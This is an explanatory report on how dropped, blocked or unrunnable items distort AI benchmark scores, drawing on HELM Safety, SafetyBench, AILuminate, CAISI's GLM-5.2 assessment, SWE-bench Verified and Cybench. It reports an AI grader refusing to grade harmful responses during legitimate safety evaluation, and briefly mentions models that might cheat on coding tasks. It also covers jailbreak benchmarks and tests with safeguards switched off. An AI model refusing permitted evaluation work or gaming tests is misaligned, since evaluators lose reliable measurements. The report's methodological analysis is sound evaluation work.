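When Kaiyom and colleagues were choosing AI graders for HELM Safety, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a usable verdict on only 72.8% of the HarmBench responses from DBRX-Instruct, one of the weaker models on that component. Claude often refused to grade harmful text. GPT-4o graded all of the responses. If the developers had used Claude and dropped the ungraded responses, they would have lost over a quarter of DBRX-Instruct's results on the hardest component, probably including many of its worst. They chose GPT-4o and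 Llama 3.1 405B instead.

Items within a single component can also differ in kind. HarmBench contains 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer scenario and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues used item response theory (IRT), which estimates each AI model's ability and each item's difficulty from the table of results, and found that a single underlying ability could not explain which models passed which items. IRT models with a separate ability for each type of request predicted held-out results better than any single-ability model, with an error of 0.258 against 0.322 for the best single-ability model. Performance on direct requests was closely correlated with performance on scenario requests (0.79), while performance on copyright requests was less correlated with the other two (0.45 and 0.60).

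They explain that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, which has little to do with how it judges danger. An evaluator could reasonably remove the copyright items for every model and get a cleaner measure of refusal. Removing them for only one model, for example because its provider blocks requests for song lyrics, would mean that its score measured a different mixture of abilities from the other models' scores.

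The audit's 81 models are a convenience sample, many come from the same few developers, and two AI graders produced all the scores. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both graders gave it full marks. Another grading rule might change the pass rates and the pattern among the three types. But the arithmetic of dropping items doesn't depend on those choices, so an evaluator should work out the possible effect for each component separately.

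### A precedent from school testing

US education officials have faced the same problem for decades. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils and publishes average scores by state. Schools may exclude some pupils with disabilities and some who are still learning English, so a state that excludes more of its struggling pupils can get a higher average. In the same way, a model can get a higher benchmark score if more of the items it does badly on are dropped.

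Many pupils who counted as untestable turned out to be testable with some help. According to NAEP's *Current Policy*, the programme didn't allow accommodations, such as extra time, before 1996. In 1998 it ran its reading test with and without accommodations. Schools excluded 9% of fourth-graders where accommodations weren't allowed and 6% where they were, according to NAEP's *Appendix Tables for 2024 Reading Report Card*.

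The 1998 results also set off a dispute over Kentucky, where the fourth-grade reading average had risen by 5.9 points since 1994 while the share of excluded pupils rose from 3.9% to 8.9%. In a worst-case analysis, the Educational Testing Service removed the lowest-scoring pupils from the 1994 results until the exclusion rates matched, and the gain was no longer statistically significant. *Impact of Exclusion Rates on NAEP 1994 to 1998 Grade 4 Reading* (Wise, 1999) instead used evidence about the excluded pupils, matching them to similar or identical pupils in Kentucky's own state test. When enough of them were added back to restore the 1994 exclusion rate, the gain was between 5.1 and 5.4 points and still significant.

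Kentucky's correction was small, but exclusions may have mattered more elsewhere. *Including Students with Disabilities and English Language Learners in NAEP* (Haertel, 2003) found a correlation of 0.57 across 36 states between the change in a state's exclusion rate from 1998 to 2002 and the change in its reading score. Other things could have changed in those states too, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the gain came from exclusion. Exclusion practices also differed widely. In 2003 Atlanta excluded 2% of its fourth-graders from the reading test and Houston 24%, partly because Houston had many more pupils with disabilities or limited English, but also because it excluded a larger share of them.

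In NISS's *Full Population Estimates for NAEP* (2009), a task force described two ways to handle pupils who could reasonably have taken the test but didn't. Officials could estimate these pupils' results, or they could redefine the population covered by the published score to exclude them. The task force preferred estimates. Benchmark developers can similarly fill in the missing results or give the score a narrower name.

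NAEP's governing board mostly tried to reduce exclusions. *NAEP Board Curbs Special Ed. and ELL Exclusions* (Sawchuk, 2010) reports that the board tightened the rules over the objections of the Education Department's statistics officials. The National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Testing and Reporting on Students with Disabilities and English Language Learners* (2010) sets a goal of testing at least 95% of all sampled pupils, and 85% of those with disabilities or limited English. Published results must flag any sample that falls short. Among pupils with disabilities, schools should consider excluding only those with the most significant cognitive disabilities, whom the state already assesses differently.

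Exclusions then fell. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Evolution of Inclusion in NAEP* reports that the national rate in fourth-grade reading dropped from 5% in 2009 to 2% in 2017. Maryland's rate dropped from 11% to 3%. Over the same period, the share of fourth-graders identified as having a disability or learning English rose from 21% to 24%, so the improvement didn't come from having fewer such pupils. The move to digital tests with built-in aids may explain part of it. In 2024 the national inclusion rate for public schools was 97%, though Boston still missed the goal in fourth grade, at 89%.

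Estimated results for excluded pupils have had a smaller role. The National Center for Education Statistics compared state reading gains from 2005 to 2007 with and without these estimates. Of 18 statistically significant gains, ten were no longer significant when the estimates were included. The District of Columbia's gain fell from 6.3 points to 3.1. The agency still treats such figures as research, not official scores.

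There is good evidence that estimating excluded pupils' scores is better than leaving them out. Hedges and Bandeira de Mello (2013), in *A Validity Study of the NAEP Full Population Estimates*, point out that exclusion has roughly the same effect on an average as giving the missing pupils the average score of those tested. Likewise, reporting B's 92% as a score for the full suite amounts to assuming that B would have been safe on 92 of the 100 items it never took. In 2011, 1,197 excluded pupils took a maths test with a calculator or easier questions and scored at about the 10th percentile on average. For these pupils, assuming the average score produced about ten times as much bias as using the research estimates. They were among the more able of the excluded pupils, so the error for the whole group may well have been larger.

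Hedges and Bandeira de Mello also suggest that if nobody could conceive of a pupil taking the test under any conditions, "the score the pupil would have got" may have no meaning, and it may be better to redefine the population. This applies to Model B on picture items. A version of B with vision would be a different model, so B has no missing result to estimate. If a server crash kept B from answering an item, the evaluator could still obtain the result. It makes sense to call the picture items inapplicable and the item interrupted by the crash not run.

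### Questions for classifying an item

NAEP's policy uses a decision tree so that schools don't each make up their own rule, and an evaluator can do the same. Evaluators can also borrow the policy's distinction between an *accommodation*, which changes how a pupil takes the test but not what it measures, and a *modification*, which changes what it measures. For instance, NAEP doesn't let staff read the passages aloud in its reading test, because the test is meant to measure reading. Typing out the words in a picture is an accommodation if the benchmark tests judgement about harmful requests, but a modification if it tests whether models notice instructions hidden in pictures.

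The evaluator should answer the first two questions before seeing any scores and apply the same answers to every target.

1. What claim will the score support, and about which configuration? A claim about a whole product includes its filters and its lack of vision. A claim about the underlying model may not include the filters.
2. Does the claim cover this kind of item? If not, remove the item for every target, which makes it curation. If so, continue.
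3. Can the target take the item in the configuration that the claim is about? If so, go to question 5. If only the evaluator's own settings prevent it, the item is *not run*.
4. Can the evaluator present the item in another form without changing what it measures? If so, do that and continue; until then, the item is *not run*. If not, the item is *inapplicable*.
5. Did the target receive the whole item and have a normal chance to respond, and did the grading work? If something outside the target got in the way, the item is *not run*.
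6. Did the response meet the benchmark's standard for a pass? If not, the item is *failed*, even if the response was empty or unreadable.

An item the model failed stays in the denominator. An item that was not run is missing data, so the evaluator should run it or show how much it could change the score. How to treat an inapplicable item depends on the claim being made, as it did for Model B.

By these criteria, B's image prompts are inapplicable if no fair text version exists. Llama-3.1-8B's 184 unreadable answers on InjecAgent are attempts, so they should stay in the denominator. If readable formatting isn't part of the claim, the evaluator should allow retries before scoring them. An unreadable answer could count as a pass on a benchmark such as AgentHarm, which treats a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

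If the provider's filter blocks a request, the block counts as a response to be scored when the claim is about the product, but the item counts as not run when the claim is about the model alone.

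## Items the model cannot receive or its filter blocks

Before classifying an item as inapplicable, not run or failed, an evaluator has to find out why the model gave no usable answer. Some causes leave a clear error message in the log, but others produce what looks like an ordinary answer and can change a score without anyone noticing.

### Limits of the model and its interface

If an evaluator sends a picture to a text-only model, the provider usually rejects the request with an error about the type of content. But some evaluation software removes the picture and sends only the text. The log then contains a normal answer to an incomplete question, and that answer often asks the user to attach the picture. Benchmark authors can avoid the problem by keeping different kinds of input apart. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate benchmarks, uses only text in its safety test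 and keeps picture prompts for a separate benchmark, so a text-only model can take the whole safety test. Authors can also use only items that need no picture, as in two of the maths sets in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation of a Chinese model, which contain only problems that need no diagram.

Poor language support is harder to spot because a model will usually return something anyway. The log shows no error, so the evaluator has to decide whether the model understood the question. For *SafetyBench*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) tested models in Chinese and English and printed a dash wherever they thought a model "does not support the corresponding language well". Of the 21 models in their main table, nine have no Chinese score and two have no English score. These models could have received the questions, so the items were not run rather than inapplicable.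 Leaving them out is reasonable for a claim about a model's judgement but not for one about deployment, because users can still type Chinese into a model that handles it badly. For a trial of AILuminate in Chinese, MLCommons included only systems whose documentation described them as fully supporting the language, which is easier for others to check than an evaluator's impression.

A language problem can also look like a safety block. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists the codes that its service returns when it blocks a prompt. The entry for the catch-all code, OTHER, notes that the service doesn't support every language. An evaluator who gets this code for a harmful prompt in a less common language can't tell whether the content or the language caused the block. Sending a few harmless prompts in the same language should help, because if the service blocks those too, the harmful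 content probably isn't the reason.

When a model can't call tools, the provider may reject the whole request because it includes a list of tools. Or the request may go through and the model describes in words what it would do, so the log contains a fluent answer and no tool calls. Such a model passes every item on a benchmark of attacks on agents, because it never acts and so can't carry out the attacker's instruction. One way to check is to give the model a harmless task that needs a single tool call. If it can't do that, its passes on the attacks are no evidence of resistance.

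An item that is too long for the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) often produces an error that gives the limit. Some software shortens the item instead, and the only sign may be an input length exactly at the limit or well below the item's real length. For a safety test, shortening is worse than an error because it may remove the harmful instruction, so that the model passes the item without receiving that instruction.

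Some multiple-choice benchmarks compare the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" and take the highest as its answer. Many commercial interfaces don't reveal these probabilities, so the log shows a rejected setting or an empty field for every item. Evaluators usually have the model write its choice instead, but they should then do this for every model, since the two methods can give different answers. Zhang and colleagues read all their models' answers from the written text. Where they couldn't find a single choice, which happened for under 1% of questions, they picked an option at random. Picking at random keeps every item in the denominator and gives the model the credit it would get from guessing.

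### Leaving out the model instead of the item

A model whose reasoning mode can't be switched off still receives every item, but under conditions the evaluator didn't intend. The log shows reasoning tokens even though the evaluator asked for none, and sometimes an empty answer because the reasoning used up the output allowance. Dropping items wouldn't help, because the unwanted reasoning affects all of them.

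Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard of seven Arabic-language benchmarks, one of them on safety, dealt with this by excluding any model whose reasoning could not be switched off. Its developers tested the remaining models with reasoning off, so the rule did not shrink any model's counted set. However, the leaderboard ranks only models that can run without reasoning, and may leave out some of the strongest models available.

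Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) also left closed models out of *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which tests whether known tricks can get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They tested only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, partly because the terms of service for closed models may forbid this kind of testing and partly because they wanted to control who kept copies of the prompts. The published results therefore cover eight models but none of the closed commercial products that many people use. Maple and colleagues expect systems with added filters to resist attacks better than models alone, but these results can't show whether they do.

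Excluding a model makes sense when the obstacle affects most or all of its items, but if it affects only a small, identifiable group of them, excluding the model discards a lot of good evidence.

### What a filter leaves in the log

A provider's content filter can block either the prompt or the model's response. According to Google Cloud's *Process blocked responses*, a blocked prompt returns feedback on why it was blocked and no candidate answers. The model never saw the prompt, so the log contains no evidence of how the model would have behaved. A blocked response is some evidence that the model complied with the request, although filters make mistakes. An evaluator who wants to judge the model alone should therefore record the two kinds of block separately.

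Evaluation software can make a blocked response look like an ordinary answer. Pydantic says its toolkit for building AI agents, by default, raises an error for a filtered response only if the response is empty. If the provider sends a stock refusal or part of an answer, the software passes it on as normal text. The evaluator then has to check the provider's stated reason for ending the response, because the text alone may look like the model's own refusal.

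DataRobot's *safety_refusal* is a software vendor's test of whether agents decline harmful requests. When a filter blocks the grading model, the test marks the item as inconclusive instead of scoring it zero. The item still needs a grade, so the evaluator should send it to another grader or a person.

### SafetyBench and the Chinese filters

SafetyBench (2023) is an early example of a benchmark cut down because of filters. Zhang and colleagues assembled 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories, including offensive language, illegal activities and mental health. They wanted to test chatbots from Chinese companies, but the companies' interfaces had strict filters that rejected questions with sensitive words. The team therefore removed questions containing highly sensitive keywords. Because the interfaces also limited the number of requests, the team then kept 300 questions per category,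 or 2,100 in total. The models answered these in Chinese after seeing five examples.

The cut made little difference to GPT-4, which scored 89.0% on the full Chinese set and 89.7% on the subset. The rise seems to come mainly from a change in weighting. The full-set score weights every question equally, so large categories count for more, while the subset has the same number of questions in each category. If we weight GPT-4's seven category scores on the full set equally, its average is 89.6%. The scores of five open-weight models also changed little, with differences ranging from a drop of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.7.

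We can't infer from these results how the Chinese products would have done on the sensitive questions. We can infer little about GPT-4's performance on them either, because the limit of 300 per category also removed many questions that weren't sensitive. If 500 of the 11,435 questions contained sensitive keywords and GPT-4 scored 20 points lower on them than on the rest, removing them would raise its average by only 0.9 points.

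Removing the keywords didn't fully solve the problem either. SparkDesk, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, still has no scores for two of the seven categories, bias and illegal activities, because its filter blocked questions in them. Zhang and colleagues rightly gave it no overall average. Its average over the other five categories is 66.3%, almost the same as the 66.4% that a 13-billion-parameter Chinese version of Llama 2 scored over all seven. But bias was a hard category for many of the models, and leaving out the same two categories would raise GPT-4's average from 89.7% to 92.3%. If SparkDesk's filter blocked all 600 questions in those categories, its score over all seven could be anywhere from 47.4% to 76.0%.

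### Why removing blocked items discards evidence

The prompts a filter blocks are often the ones that matter most to a safety evaluation. If the evaluator removes them for every model, the comparison no longer covers how any model, filtered or not, handles the most sensitive topics. SafetyBench's subset dropped the same sensitive questions for open-weight models as for filtered products, although the open-weight models could have answered them.

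A filter's decision to block a prompt is also evidence of how well the product works. Dropping blocked prompts from the results hides correct blocks of harmful requests, as well as mistaken blocks of harmless ones, such as a question about weapons for a history lesson.

SafetyBench had a better case for removing items than a refusal test would. Its questions ask the model to choose the safest or most accurate option, so a refusal is not a correct answer, and a block doesn't show whether the model knew which option to choose. SafetyBench also removed the same questions for every model on the subset, which makes this curation rather than an applicability filter, and it published full-set results for the models that could take all the questions. But it could have kept more evidence by sending the sensitive questions anyway and reporting how many each product blocked in each category. Request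 limits might have made this slow, though even a small sample would have given readers a rough block rate.

### Three ways to score a blocked prompt

Suppose an evaluator sends the same 20 harmful prompts to two products, P and Q. P has a filter that blocks 8 of them, and its model responds safely to 9 of the other 12. Q has no filter and responds safely to 16 of the 20.

| Treatment of a block | P's score | Q's score | Higher score |
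|---|---|---|---|
| Safe refusal | 17 of 20 = 85% | 16 of 20 = 80% | P |
| Failure | 9 of 20 = 45% | 16 of 20 = 80% | Q |
| Excluded | 9 of 12 = 75% | 16 of 20 = 80% | Q |

Counting a block as a safe refusal gives the right score for the product, and by that score P is safer than Q on these prompts. Counting a block as a failure makes no sense here, but it can happen by accident if the scoring code looks for a written refusal and finds an empty answer. Excluding the blocks scores P's model on only the 12 prompts that the filter let through, so the result isn't comparable with Q's.

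To find out how P's model behaves alone, the evaluator needs its responses to the 8 blocked prompts. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, which covers the filters on its Azure OpenAI service, describes a setting that labels content without blocking it, which customers can use with Microsoft's approval. If P's provider offered the same setting, one run could give scores for both the model and the product. Suppose the model responded safely to 3 of the 8 prompts. It would score 12 of 20, or 60%, while the product would still score 85%. The 75% calculated by excluding the blocked prompts would have overstated the model's score by 15 points.

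How to treat a block also depends on the kind of prompt. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* describes a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. On the harmless prompts, a helpful answer is a pass and a refusal is a failure. If P's filter blocked 2 of 10 harmless prompts and its model answered the other 8 well, P should score 80%. Excluding the blocks, or counting every block as safe, would raise the score to 100% and hide that the filter is too strict.

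In a dangerous-capability test, an item blocked by the filter counts as a failed attempt if the evaluator is making a claim about the public product. If the claim is about the model's underlying ability, the evaluator should rerun the item with the filter off.

### How AILuminate and HELM Safety treat blocks

AILuminate tests whole products. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines the system under test as everything between receiving a prompt and producing a response, including any filters. Changing any part of it, even the system prompt, makes it a different system for the benchmark's purposes. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the score as the number of unsafe responses divided by the total number of responses. A refusal message from a filter is not an unsafe response, so it counts in the product's favour.

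MLCommons also requires anyone taking its official test to run every prompt, and it says that an equal comparison depends on this. How an evaluator counts blocked prompts can change the final grade, which depends on the ratio of a system's unsafe rate to that of a reference system. The official test has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories. Suppose a system gives 120 unsafe responses to the 12,000 prompts and its filter blocks 3,000 others. Its unsafe rate is 1.0% if the blocks count as safe and 1.33% if the evaluator excludes them. If the reference rate is 0.8%, the system is graded Good in the first case and Fair in the second.

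The rules are less clear when a block produces an error instead of a response. The MLCommons guide doesn't cover this case. In the newer jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues count a clear refusal as safe, but they divide by the number of "evaluated" responses, which would allow a response to be dropped from the denominator if the grading system couldn't evaluate it.

MLCommons acknowledges that a system could do well on AILuminate while producing nothing useful, although it considers such systems unusual. The jailbreak results may contain a milder version of the problem. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised prompts than to the same requests in plain language. Maple and colleagues suggest several reasons, including real robustness, errors by the grading system and a failure to understand the disguised prompts. They recommend reading safety scores alongside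 capability scores, which would help identify models that are safe only because they can't follow the request.

HELM Safety, the Stanford leaderboard, tests models through a mix of open weights and commercial interfaces. Kaiyom and colleagues explain how they handled a grading model's refusal to grade, but not how they score a blocked or empty reply from the model being tested. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* uses results from a later version of the leaderboard and reports 32,400 responses for 81 models and 400 items, exactly one for each pair. If filters blocked any of these prompts, the leaderboard must have scored the blocks instead of dropping them. An empty reply contains nothing harmful, so the graders may well have rated it safe, but users of the leaderboard can't confirm this.

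### Safeguards on or off

Evaluators should name any filters beside the result, because filters are part of the configuration. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* does this in its first set of AILuminate results. Mistral Large received a grade of Fair through the company's standard interface and Good with added moderation of its output. The smaller Ministral 8B improved by the same amount. A reader told only that Mistral Large earned a Good might deploy the version that earned a Fair. In the Chinese trial, MLCommons went further and listed products with safeguards and bare models in separate tables.

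In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested closed US models with their system-level safeguards off for some measurements and on for others. These safeguards are the filters and classifiers that a developer adds around a model. CAISI measured the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with them off, to reduce refusals and find the most that the models could do. To measure safeguards and resistance to hijacking, it tested closed US models with them on, as the public would encounter them. It left the models' refusal training untouched in both cases.

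CAISI ran ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, with Opus 4.8's outer safeguards off. Opus 4.8 captured 38.1% of the available points, and GLM-5.2 captured 21.4%. Suppose the safeguards had been on and had stopped half of Opus 4.8's runs before it captured anything. If those runs were typical of the rest, scoring them as zero would have cut Opus 4.8's score to about 19%, making GLM-5.2 appear to be the more capable attacker. Dropping the stopped runs could also have biased the score, because it would then cover only the tasks that the classifiers failed to recognise as dangerous.

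CAISI reused ten ExploitBench tasks in the safeguard test, with the safeguards on and a different measure. It counted how many messages the model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter stopped it. The test therefore measured blocks instead of treating them as an obstacle to getting a result. GLM-5.2 did not refuse on any of the ten tasks.

The models still differed in their filters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models on its own servers without added filters, and it warns that tests through the developers' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards. The comparison is therefore between US products with their filters and Chinese models as someone would run them on their own hardware. This is sensible if the concern is a malicious user, who can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. It is weaker evidence about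 an ordinary customer of Z.ai's own service, which might have filters that CAISI didn't test.

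## Items the evaluator's infrastructure cannot run

Some benchmark items require the evaluator to set up and run software. A coding task, for example, comes with a software project that the evaluator has to install on its own machines, in the right version and with the right supporting packages. If the installation goes wrong, even a correct answer can fail. Evaluators often leave such tasks out, and because their machines differ, they leave out different tasks. The best documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 tasks.

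### How a coding task passes or fails

Each task starts from a reported fault that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the grading software then runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. The first group fails on the original code and passes once the fault is gone. The second group passes both before and after the fix, and checks that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

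One broken test is therefore enough to make a task fail. If a test in the second group fetches a file from the internet and the machine has no connection, the task fails whatever the model wrote. OpenAI listed faulty environments, unfair tests and vague descriptions as reasons the original SWE-bench underestimated models. To build the Verified version, it had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI removed any task that drew a serious objection from at least one of them. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the 500 from the rest.

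The reviewers mainly judged task descriptions and tests, so their approval couldn't guarantee that a task would run on every company's machines. OpenAI and the benchmark's developers also released grading software that runs each task in a container, a sealed environment with the task's software already installed. This helps, but evaluators kept finding tasks that didn't work for them.

### Different counts under one name

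| Evaluator | Tasks counted | Tasks missing | Distance between the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6 points |
| Epoch AI | 484 | 16 | 3.2 points |
| Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 | 2.2 points |
| Anthropic, for the Claude 4 models | 500 | 0 | 0 |

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 describes SWE-bench Verified as having 489 problems. A reader new to the benchmark would assume that 489 is the full suite and not know that 11 tasks were missing.

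The three shorter lists may omit different tasks. They share only 450 tasks if their omissions don't overlap at all, and 477 if each longer list of omissions contains the shorter ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations of models, says it excluded 16 items, typically because some tests need network access or some projects are incompatible with the versions of other packages that the task specifies. The network problem arises partly because Epoch cuts off access to stop models from cheating. That rule is sensible, but an evaluator could follow it and still keep many of the tasks by opening the connection only for grading, after the model has finished.

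Anthropic fixed its setup and ran all 500 tasks on its later models, so the tasks it had left out earlier were *not run* rather than inapplicable.

### The argument over GPT-5

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reported a score of 74.5% for the model on all 500 tasks, and noted at the end that OpenAI reported its scores on 477. Two days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9% for GPT-5 and called it state of the art. GPT-5's lead over Opus 4.1 was 0.4 points, but the two models were scored on different sets of tasks.

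OpenAI named all 23 omitted tasks, so anyone can check them or remove them from another model's results. It was less clear about why it omitted them. Under the chart, OpenAI described them as problems whose solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", but in a footnote it described them as problems that "could not run" there. A task whose solution passes four times out of five fits the first description but not the second. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), published the same day, describes the other 477 as a fixed subset that the company had validated on its internal infrastructure.

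OpenAI used the same 477 tasks for all its models, so the omission is curation within its own table, but it becomes an applicability filter when a score is compared with another company's. Within the table, GPT-5 led the older o3, which scored 69.1%, by 5.8 points. In the worst case, where GPT-5 failed all 23 missing tasks and o3 solved them all, GPT-5 would still have led by 71.5% to 70.5%.

A critic named Graham objected that month by counting all 23 tasks as failures, which would put GPT-5 below both Opus 4.1 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the release, called this calculation "maximally uncharitable" and thought it invalid. Mowshowitz had described the published scores of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 as a virtual tie, and wanted to wait for third-party results.

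Zero out of 23 is a poor estimate of how GPT-5 would have done on the missing tasks, since a model that solves three quarters of the others would surely solve some of these, but it gives a correct lower bound. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on the other 477 tasks, so its score on all 500 would be between 71.5%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 76.1%, if it solved them all. Opus 4.1's 74.5% is inside that range, so we can't tell from the two published scores which model would have led on all 500. GPT-5 would have needed more than 78.1% on its 477 tasks to be sure of a lead.

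At its published rate, GPT-5 would have solved 17 of the 23 missing tasks, and it needed about 15 to match Opus 4.1. Its lead therefore rests on about two tasks, and would disappear if GPT-5's solve rate were only nine percentage points lower on the omitted tasks than on the rest.

Anthropic could have made the comparison fairer by rescoring Opus 4.1 on the 477 tasks both companies had run. This needed no new runs, because Anthropic had run all 500 tasks and OpenAI had published the names of the 23 it left out. Opus 4.1 would have scored between 73.3%, if it had solved all 23, and 78.1%, if it had solved none. It would have beaten GPT-5's 74.9% if it had solved 15 or fewer of them.

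### Where the missing tasks came from

The absence of the 23 tasks matters much more because they weren't a random draw from the 500. The table compares OpenAI's list with the number of tasks from each project, which the software developer Simon Willison gives in a post on the benchmark.

| Project | Tasks in the full suite | Omitted by OpenAI | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 2 | 1% |
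| SymPy | 75 | 0 | 0% |
| Sphinx | 44 | 4 | 9% |
| Matplotlib | 34 | 7 | 21% |
| Astropy | 22 | 3 | 14% |
| Pylint | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| The other six | 84 | 4 | 5% |

Django supplies nearly half the benchmark but only 2 of the omitted tasks. Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, accounts for 7% of the benchmark and 30% of the omissions. We'd expect this pattern if setup faults caused the omissions, since tasks from one project tend to share packages and break together.

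The pattern of omissions doesn't show whether they raised or lowered the score, since that depends on how well GPT-5 does on Matplotlib and Pylint tasks. Reweighting by project would correct for uneven omissions across projects, but not for differences within a project, for example if the Matplotlib tasks that are harder to install are also harder to solve.

### How much Epoch AI's check settles

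The best evidence that the omissions hardly matter comes from Epoch AI, which checked the results of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, on a public leaderboard that uses all 500 tasks. The model scored 59.9% there and would have scored 59.8% without the 16 tasks Epoch excludes. Epoch also found that at least one run on an earlier version of that leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16, so most of them can be run on some infrastructure and solved. Excluding the 16 tasks could raise a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved every other task and none of those, and Epoch expects the real effect to be far smaller.

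The check found an effect of 0.1 points, far smaller than the gap of nearly six points between GPT-5 and o3, which suggests that the exclusions don't make these scores worthless. The check is less useful for judging a lead of 0.4 points, partly because Epoch excluded 16 tasks and OpenAI excluded 23, and partly because the check used a weaker model.

Judging from the two percentages, GPT-5 mini solved about 10 of the 16 tasks, or 63%, so removing them changed its score little because that is close to its rate on the other tasks. A stronger model has a higher rate on the other tasks, so it would have to solve more of the 16 to be equally unaffected, but no run on that leaderboard had solved five of them. A model that solved 74.9% of the other 484 tasks and all of the remaining 11 would score 74.7% on the full suite, 0.2 points lower than with the 16 removed.

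If the same proportion held for OpenAI's 23, about 16 would be solvable. Even if GPT-5 had solved all of those, its full-suite score would be 74.6%, about the same as Opus 4.1's 74.5%. The assumption may well be wrong, because the two lists came from different machines and a newer model might solve tasks that earlier ones couldn't. Still, Epoch's figures are compatible with GPT-5's lead disappearing.

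### Results from shared task lists

Third-party results disagreed. According to Mowshowitz, Opus 4.1 scored 63% in Epoch's early runs, and GPT-5 scored 59% on a medium reasoning setting. Mowshowitz estimated that GPT-5 would score about 61% on the high setting, which OpenAI had used. The benchmark's team, SWE-bench (2025), ran GPT-5 through a simple agent program and found it about level with Claude Sonnet 4, with Claude Opus 4 ahead of both. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ranked GPT-5 first by 3.8% on a 500-task version, where Claude Sonnet 4 had previously led.

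Each of these evaluators used one task list for all its models, so missing items can't explain why the rankings differ. The more likely cause is the agent program around the model, which supplies the instructions and tools and limits how long the model can work. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking its solutions thoroughly, but didn't give it to o3 because it found that the prompt didn't help o3. Willison notes that the public leaderboard's use of one system prompt for every model makes the comparison fairer but doesn't measure how much a better prompt or agent program could improve the results.

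GPT-5 scored about 16 points lower in Epoch's early test than in OpenAI's. The 23 missing tasks could have inflated OpenAI's figure by at most 3.4 points. A reader who wanted to know which model was better at programming in August 2025 therefore had more reason to ask about the agent program than about the missing tasks, though either was enough to reverse a lead of 0.4 points.

OpenAI developed the benchmark partly to track whether models could act autonomously, a risk category in its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. Counting a broken task as a failure could hide an ability, so the cautious figure for tracking that risk is the upper bound of GPT-5's result, 76.1%. A claim to have the best coding model on the market would more cautiously use the lower bound, 71.5%.

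### Perfect scores on part of Cybench

Cybench is a dangerous-capability test of 40 hacking challenges. In each one, the model must find and exploit a weakness to recover a hidden string called a flag. Anthropic has run only part of the test for some of its models, while other evaluators have run all 40 challenges. With so few items, each missing challenge is worth 2.5 percentage points, more than ten times as much as a missing task in SWE-bench Verified.

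Suppose a developer runs 35 of the challenges and its model solves them all. The published score is 100%, but the score on the full suite could be anywhere from 87.5% to 100%. With 37 challenges the lower bound would be 92.5%, and with 30 it would be 75%. A perfect score on a subset can be higher than the full-suite score but never lower.

Suppose another evaluator runs all 40 challenges on a second model, which solves 38 and scores 95%. The first model looks stronger, but it would fall behind if it failed three of the five challenges it wasn't given. If both models solved all 35 challenges that the first was given, only the other five could show a difference between them.

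The perfect score does show that the model can solve those 35 challenges under the test conditions, which is often all a safety evaluator needs. If a company has decided to add safeguards once a model solves half of Cybench's 40 challenges, the model reaches that threshold with its twentieth solved challenge, even if it would have failed the five that weren't run.

Missing challenges matter more when the result is meant to show that a model is below the threshold. If the model had solved 17 of the 35, its published score of 48.6% would be just under the threshold, but on the full suite it could have solved as many as 22 of 40, or 55%. The developer couldn't claim on this evidence that the model was below the threshold. A model that solved 20 or more would be over it regardless of how it would have done on the five missing challenges.

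Which challenges are missing also matters. A challenge that needs several connected machines or an unusual type of processor is harder to set up than one that consists of a single encrypted file. If the challenges that are harder to set up are also more like a real attack, the subset leaves out the part of the test most relevant to real harm. An evaluator should therefore report the number of missing challenges, name them, and describe what each one requires.

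A perfect score also depends on how many attempts the model had. If a challenge counts as solved when any one of ten attempts succeeds, a model that succeeds one time in five will get credit for it about 89% of the time. If one model's score covers 35 challenges at ten attempts each and another's covers 40 at one attempt each, restoring the missing five challenges would still leave the difference in attempts.

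### Telling a broken task from a failed one

Evaluators usually check that a task works by running a reference solution, an answer already known to be correct. They need this check because a model's failure could also mean the task is broken. For a coding task, the reference solution is the fix the project's developers wrote. For a hacking challenge, it is a script that carries out the known attack and recovers the flag.

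The evaluator runs the reference solution in the same environment and under the same network rules as the model's answer. It should also run the tests with no solution, to confirm that the tests for the fault fail. A task whose tests pass with nothing changed would give every model unearned credit.

| Reference solution | Model's answer | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every time | Passes | Passed |
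| Passes every time | Fails | Failed |
| Fails every time | Fails | Not run, until someone repairs the environment |
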